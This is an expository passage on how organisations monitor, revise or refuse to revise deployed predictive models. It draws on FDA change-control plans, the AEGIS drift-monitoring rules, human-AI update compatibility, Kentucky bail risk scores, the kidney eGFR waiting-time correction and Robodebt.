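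The reply is convincing when the manufacturer wants the device to do something new. For example, skin-lesion software designed for doctors could falsely reassure a patient who uses it alone, and testing it with doctors would not reveal this. The reply is less convincing when conditions have changed and the device needs repair to keep doing its original job. The median 510(k) took 151 days in 2024, and at that pace a hospital would have to use a deteriorating model for five months or manage without it.

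A plan can partly solve this by specifying the repair instead of the cause. For example, a manufacturer could plan to shift a model's intercept whenever predicted deaths exceed actual deaths by 20% for two quarters in a row. The manufacturer would not need to know whether a new treatment, a pandemic or a change in record-keeping would cause the gap. The plan would fix the size of the permitted shift and the test the new version must pass. This works for the smaller repairs described earlier, but not for a problem that requires new kinds of data or a different reference standard.

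The test data can also become outdated, so a version that is correct for current patients may fail the test. A more useful plan would add recent cases to the test at set intervals, although the manufacturer would then need a rule for comparing results from different sets of patients.

Monitoring remains a separate problem, because a plan is useful only if someone notices that the device needs repair. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want the FDA to have new powers to monitor devices after release, while others consider its existing powers flexible enough. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs changes to the law to monitor these devices.

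### Turning monitoring results into decisions

AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues propose, connects monitoring to defined responses. Each time new data arrive, the software retrains the model and answers two separate questions: whether the hospital can release the new version, and whether the version already in use is still safe. In a demonstration with a model that predicts sepsis, it applied these rules in order to each new version:

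1. Reject it if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first version.
3. Approve it with conditions if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

The drift score depends on how many of 34 monitored features have a significantly different distribution in the new data. A drift score above 0.90 is one trigger for a separate alarm that covers the version in use. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723, and the software approved the next five versions, which used data from the same hospital. Afdideh and colleagues then introduced problems to test the rules.

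| Version | What changed | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Data from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Training data from both hospitals | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approval, with an alarm |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 1.000 | Rejection, with an alarm |

Version 10 shows why the two questions need separate answers. A hospital that asked only whether to release the new version would reject it and keep the old one, which was also failing. The hospital would need a third option, such as returning to an earlier version that still works or switching the model off.

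The software approved version 8 without review, even though version 8's sensitivity was lower than version 7's and more than 0.015 below the first version's. Afdideh and colleagues report that simpler rules without the separate alarm would have sent it to clinical review. A hospital adopting such a system would have to decide whether an alarm about the old version justifies relaxing the standard for the new one.

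Afdideh and colleagues designed these cases to trigger particular decisions, so they test whether the software follows its rules, not whether it would notice real problems. A second test used real differences between two hospitals. At the 0.30 threshold, the software raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the same hospital. It detected none of the batches from the other hospital when each contained 100 patients, 11% at 200 patients, and all of them at 500. An intensive care unit that admits ten patients a day would therefore need about seven weeks of data for reliable detection.

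A demonstration on brain-tumour scans shows how a fixed benchmark can stop updates. The software measured how well each version's outline of a tumour overlapped with an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Version 7 scored 0.742 on a fixed set of test scans and became the standard for later versions. The software rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, although all were above the safety floor of 0.676. Version 11, one of the five, scored 0.931 on newly arriving scans. Without version 7's score on the same scans, we cannot tell whether the rule prevented a decline or blocked a useful adaptation.

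The thresholds in both demonstrations are illustrative, and the drift score responds only to changes in the mix of cases. Such a score would have missed the payroll reform in the benefits office example, because the reform changed an error rate but not the mix of households.

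## Studies of how organisations adopt, delay or refuse revisions

Few manufacturers have obtained advance permission to change their devices, and even a permitted revision achieves little if users misunderstand it or work around it. Researchers have studied these reactions in experiments with individual users, in bail decisions, in the US kidney transplant system and in surveys of hospitals.

### Users who have learned when to trust a system

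People who work with an automated adviser learn where it tends to be right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make wrong decisions about those patients.

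The *compatibility score* measures how many of the old version's correct answers survive an update:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 88, including 72 of the 80 that the old one got right. The score is 72/80, or 0.9. The update corrected 16 of the 20 old errors and introduced eight new ones. A score of 0.9 is only slightly above the score of about 0.88 expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, and the lowest possible score at these accuracies is 0.85.

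Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people by paying online workers to play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. Always accepting would also have earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

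Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For another group, Marvin started making errors on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than they would have with the less accurate old version, because they had to learn again when to trust Marvin.

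Under the game's payments, this can happen in the example with a score of 0.9. A worker who accepts the old version's answers only in the 80 cases it gets right earns $3.20. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she accepts 72 correct answers and eight wrong ones and earns $2.88 − $1.28 = $1.60. Once she learns the new pattern of errors, she can earn $3.52.

Marvin's users found out immediately whether each decision was right. A benefits officer who waits three months for a result would take much longer to relearn. But an experienced officer might notice some of the new errors unaided, whereas Bansal and colleagues designed the task so that nobody could become good at it without Marvin.

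Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved discrimination in all three tasks, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Models trained on 200 records are unstable, so most real updates are probably more compatible than these. Fibresolve's second version, for example, kept 220 of the first version's 222 correct answers, a score of 0.99.

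Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. In the tests, a small penalty improved compatibility and reduced performance only a little, while a large one reduced performance more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users but tests it on stored data, so it does not replicate the experiment with people. In one test, the "users" are categories of people in a dataset, such as husbands and wives.

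### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Users can also understand a revision and choose not to follow it. When Kentucky judges set bail, they see a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released. A 2011 law required judges to consider this prediction and made release without money bail the recommended choice for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could still decide otherwise.

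The economist Albright studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that the recommendations attached to risk scores changed what judges did. The predictions had stayed the same, so better information about defendants cannot explain the effect. A designer can therefore change a system's influence by changing the recommendations, without changing the model.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson followed the change for longer in a 2018 study. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory, with a larger rise among those rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were returning to their earlier habits, and a policy researcher in Kentucky said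 they were overriding the tool.

An evaluation that ended after a few months would have missed the reversal. But over several years other things can also change, such as the mix of defendants, so the tool's fading influence may not explain all of the reversal.

Judges may also override a score for reasons other than habit. They may have information the software lacks, or may have seen earlier decisions to release defendants turn out badly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines another motive, judges' concern for legitimacy. If a score misrepresents a defendant's risk, it can damage the standing of the judge who relied on it. Mistaken releases are also more visible than mistaken detentions, because a released defendant who commits a serious crime may be in the news, while nobody can observe that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble.

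Judges outside Kentucky have also departed from advice. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

### Correcting kidney waiting times

Kentucky's law changed only new decisions. A revision of the rules for kidney transplants also changed the effects of old ones.

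Doctors estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that kidneys remove. The result is the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), and a lower figure means worse function. For years, some formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same age, sex and creatinine. US patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below, so these formulas made some Black patients start later.

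Suppose a formula multiplies a Black patient's eGFR by 1.16. When her unadjusted figure reaches 20, the formula gives 23.2, so she will not qualify until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.2. If that figure falls by two points a year, she loses 1.4 years of waiting time.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for allocating organs. On 27 June 2022, its board voted to ban kidney-function formulas that include a race term, and the ban took effect on 27 July. But the ban did not correct the waiting-time start dates that these formulas had delayed for people already on the list. The board unanimously approved a correction on 5 December, and it took effect on 5 January 2023 (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). The approved policy made participation compulsory for transplant programmes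 (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*), whereas the original proposal would have let them choose whether to take part.

Each programme had a year to do the following:

1. Tell every kidney candidate on its list about the coming review.
2. Identify Black candidates who had joined the list before the July 2022 ban.
3. Look in their records for a test that gave an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.
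4. Send the evidence to OPTN, which would move the candidate's start date back to the date of that test.
5. Send a second notice to all kidney candidates.

According to HealthDay's summary of a 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, 21,119 candidates had received a correction by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Together they gained 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 each, so some gained far more than the median. Good Morning America describes a patient whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015. In an earlier study reported by CU Anschutz, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year.

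More waiting time helps candidates only if it leads to a transplant. Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy and found an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The timing and the direct link between waiting time and priority make a causal effect plausible, although the study was not a randomised trial.

Moving one person up a queue can move others down. HCPLive (2026) reports that the study found no significant change in transplants from deceased donors among other candidates. That is reassuring, but a small loss would be hard to detect. Black candidates made up 31% of the total. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same and every extra transplant for Black candidates had meant one fewer for the other 69%, that group would have lost only about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. Overall transplant rates also rose slightly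 over the period, which could have hidden such a loss.

Critics could also object that a policy meant to remove race from a calculation uses race to decide who can get a correction. However, the old formulas had raised estimates only for Black patients, so only they could have lost waiting time in this way. Each candidate also needed a test result that showed the loss.

That requirement left out people whose old results were missing, although OPTN says patients could sometimes supply the records themselves. The correction also could not help people who had died waiting or had never joined the list. According to commentary in ConsultantLive on the study, getting onto the list remains difficult.

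### Who checks the models in hospitals

The kidney correction began with a decision by a national body, but with most hospital software, someone at the hospital has to notice a problem first. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey of US hospitals to measure how many check their predictive models on their own patients. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, or about 40% and 29% of all hospitals.

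Hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had developed them themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. But MedTech Dive reports that 79% of hospitals using predictive models had models from the company that supplied their patient-record system, and 59% had tools from other outside companies. The hospitals that rely most on a vendor's claims may therefore be the least able to test them.

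A later brief from the federal health technology office, ASTP/ONC, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. It also reports that most of these hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and bias, and monitored or evaluated them after installation.

Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital that tested one model once could count as having evaluated its models, even though a single test would miss later drift. The surveys also contain little information about what happened after an evaluation, and a hospital may find a fault that it cannot repair under its licence.

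### Discretion in the hands of designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) offers one explanation for why some revisions spread and others fade. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials who deal with the public use their judgement in each case. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software handles the cases, and the main discretion belongs to the analysts and designers who decide how it works. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) restate the theory for organisations that also use data science.

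If the theory is right, a software revision should change every decision at once where officials have lost their discretion, but officials who still have it can undo the revision one case at a time. Albright found that the designers' recommendations influenced judges in Kentucky, but the judges could still reject them, and the effect shrank.

Robodebt fits the first description better, because ending income averaging required a decision at the top. But the scheme contradicts Bovens and Zouridis's claim that information technology had nearly perfected the implementation of the law. Robodebt applied its designers' rule consistently, but the rule was unlawful. Bovens and Zouridis did foresee the danger of leaving designers' discretion unchecked, and asked how agencies could still treat people fairly in difficult cases.

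The kidney case is a mixture, because the national board could ban a formula everywhere on one date, but local staff had to search old records to correct its effects. Hospitals that buy their models extend the theory further, because designers outside the organisation make the important choices, and neither staff nor patients can easily question those designers.

### Unchanged rules and added layers

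Political scientists have also studied how institutions change without an open decision to replace them. *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) describes several kinds of gradual change.

In *policy drift*, a rule stays the same but its effects change because circumstances do. The term is narrower than statistical drift because it also implies that those in charge fail to adjust the rule. The benefits office's model after the payroll reform is an example if managers see the extra fruitless reviews and do nothing. Hospitals that never check their models after installation risk the same outcome. Robodebt is not an example, because averaging was wrong from the start. The race term in kidney formulas doesn't fit well either, because it had delayed some Black patients for as long as programmes used it, and what changed was the willingness to remove it.

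*Layering* means adding new rules on top of old ones. Kentucky's law added a recommendation but left judges' discretion in place, and judges gradually returned to their earlier practice. The kidney correction was also layered, since it changed start dates within the existing system of priority by waiting time. It lasted better because programmes had to confirm that they had finished the work, and because a corrected date stays in the record without anyone having to choose it again. Whether a layered reform lasts therefore depends on whether people working under the old rule can avoid the new one.

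Streeck and Thelen warn that researchers tend to understate gradual change or dismiss it as minor adjustment. An organisation can make the same mistake with its own systems. If the share of cases sent for review rises by half a percentage point each month, no single monthly report looks alarming, but after three years the share has risen by 18 points.

Neither category explains why officials keep a rule after learning that it is wrong. Capoccia, a political scientist, argues that existing institutions can give the people in charge power over when reform happens, which lets them steer, delay or prevent it. Robodebt fits this argument well because the officials who received the legal warnings also controlled what ministers and the Ombudsman heard about them. Kidney programmes were less able to delay because OPTN had set a deadline.

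### Good and bad reasons for refusing to revise

One serious reason for leaving past decisions alone is *legal finality*, the principle that a decision stands once the time for appeals has passed. It lets people plan and keeps old disputes from taking up all the time available for new ones. If the benefits office changed a rule and reopened five years of claims, 600,000 in all, reviewing them by hand at 500 a month would take 100 years. The workload is a weaker objection when software can recalculate the result from stored facts, or when staff can narrow the search, as kidney programmes did by looking for a particular test result.

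Another reason is that people rely on official decisions, for example by spending the benefits they receive. If the office discovers that it has overpaid a household by €50 a month for two years, reclaiming the €1,200 could cause serious hardship, although the household did nothing wrong. A household that was underpaid by the same amount will rarely be worse off for receiving the missing money. Reliance is therefore a better argument against revisions that take something away than against those that repair a loss. Other kidney candidates may have relied on their place in the queue, but that place was never guaranteed.

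Equal treatment over time usually favours keeping a rule unchanged, but once an organisation has decided to change it, the same principle can favour applying the change retroactively. Without the kidney correction, a Black candidate who joined the list in June 2022 could have kept a late start date, while a similar candidate who joined in August would have avoided one.

Other reasons for not revising a system protect the organisation more than the people it serves. A contract that forbids recalibrating a vendor's model legally binds a hospital, but the hospital can still switch the model off and ask for better terms at renewal.

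*Sunk cost* is money that an organisation has spent and cannot recover. Suppose the benefits office spent €60,000 on a rule and could replace it for €20,000 with one that saves €4,000 a month. The replacement pays for itself in five months whether the old rule cost €60,000 or nothing. A manager who approved the old rule may still resist, because replacing it so soon makes the first decision look bad.

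Fear of liability can stop an organisation from even investigating. A legal opinion or an accuracy test creates a record of what managers knew, which claimants may later use in court. Documents published by the Royal Commission strengthened the second Robodebt class action in this way. But delay also increases the number of people with a claim. Robodebt continued for more than a year after an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible.

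Organisations can give a good reason while acting on a bad one. One check is whether they apply the stated reason consistently. The department that ran Robodebt asked people to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, so it could hardly have cited finality as a reason not to correct its own mistakes from the same period.
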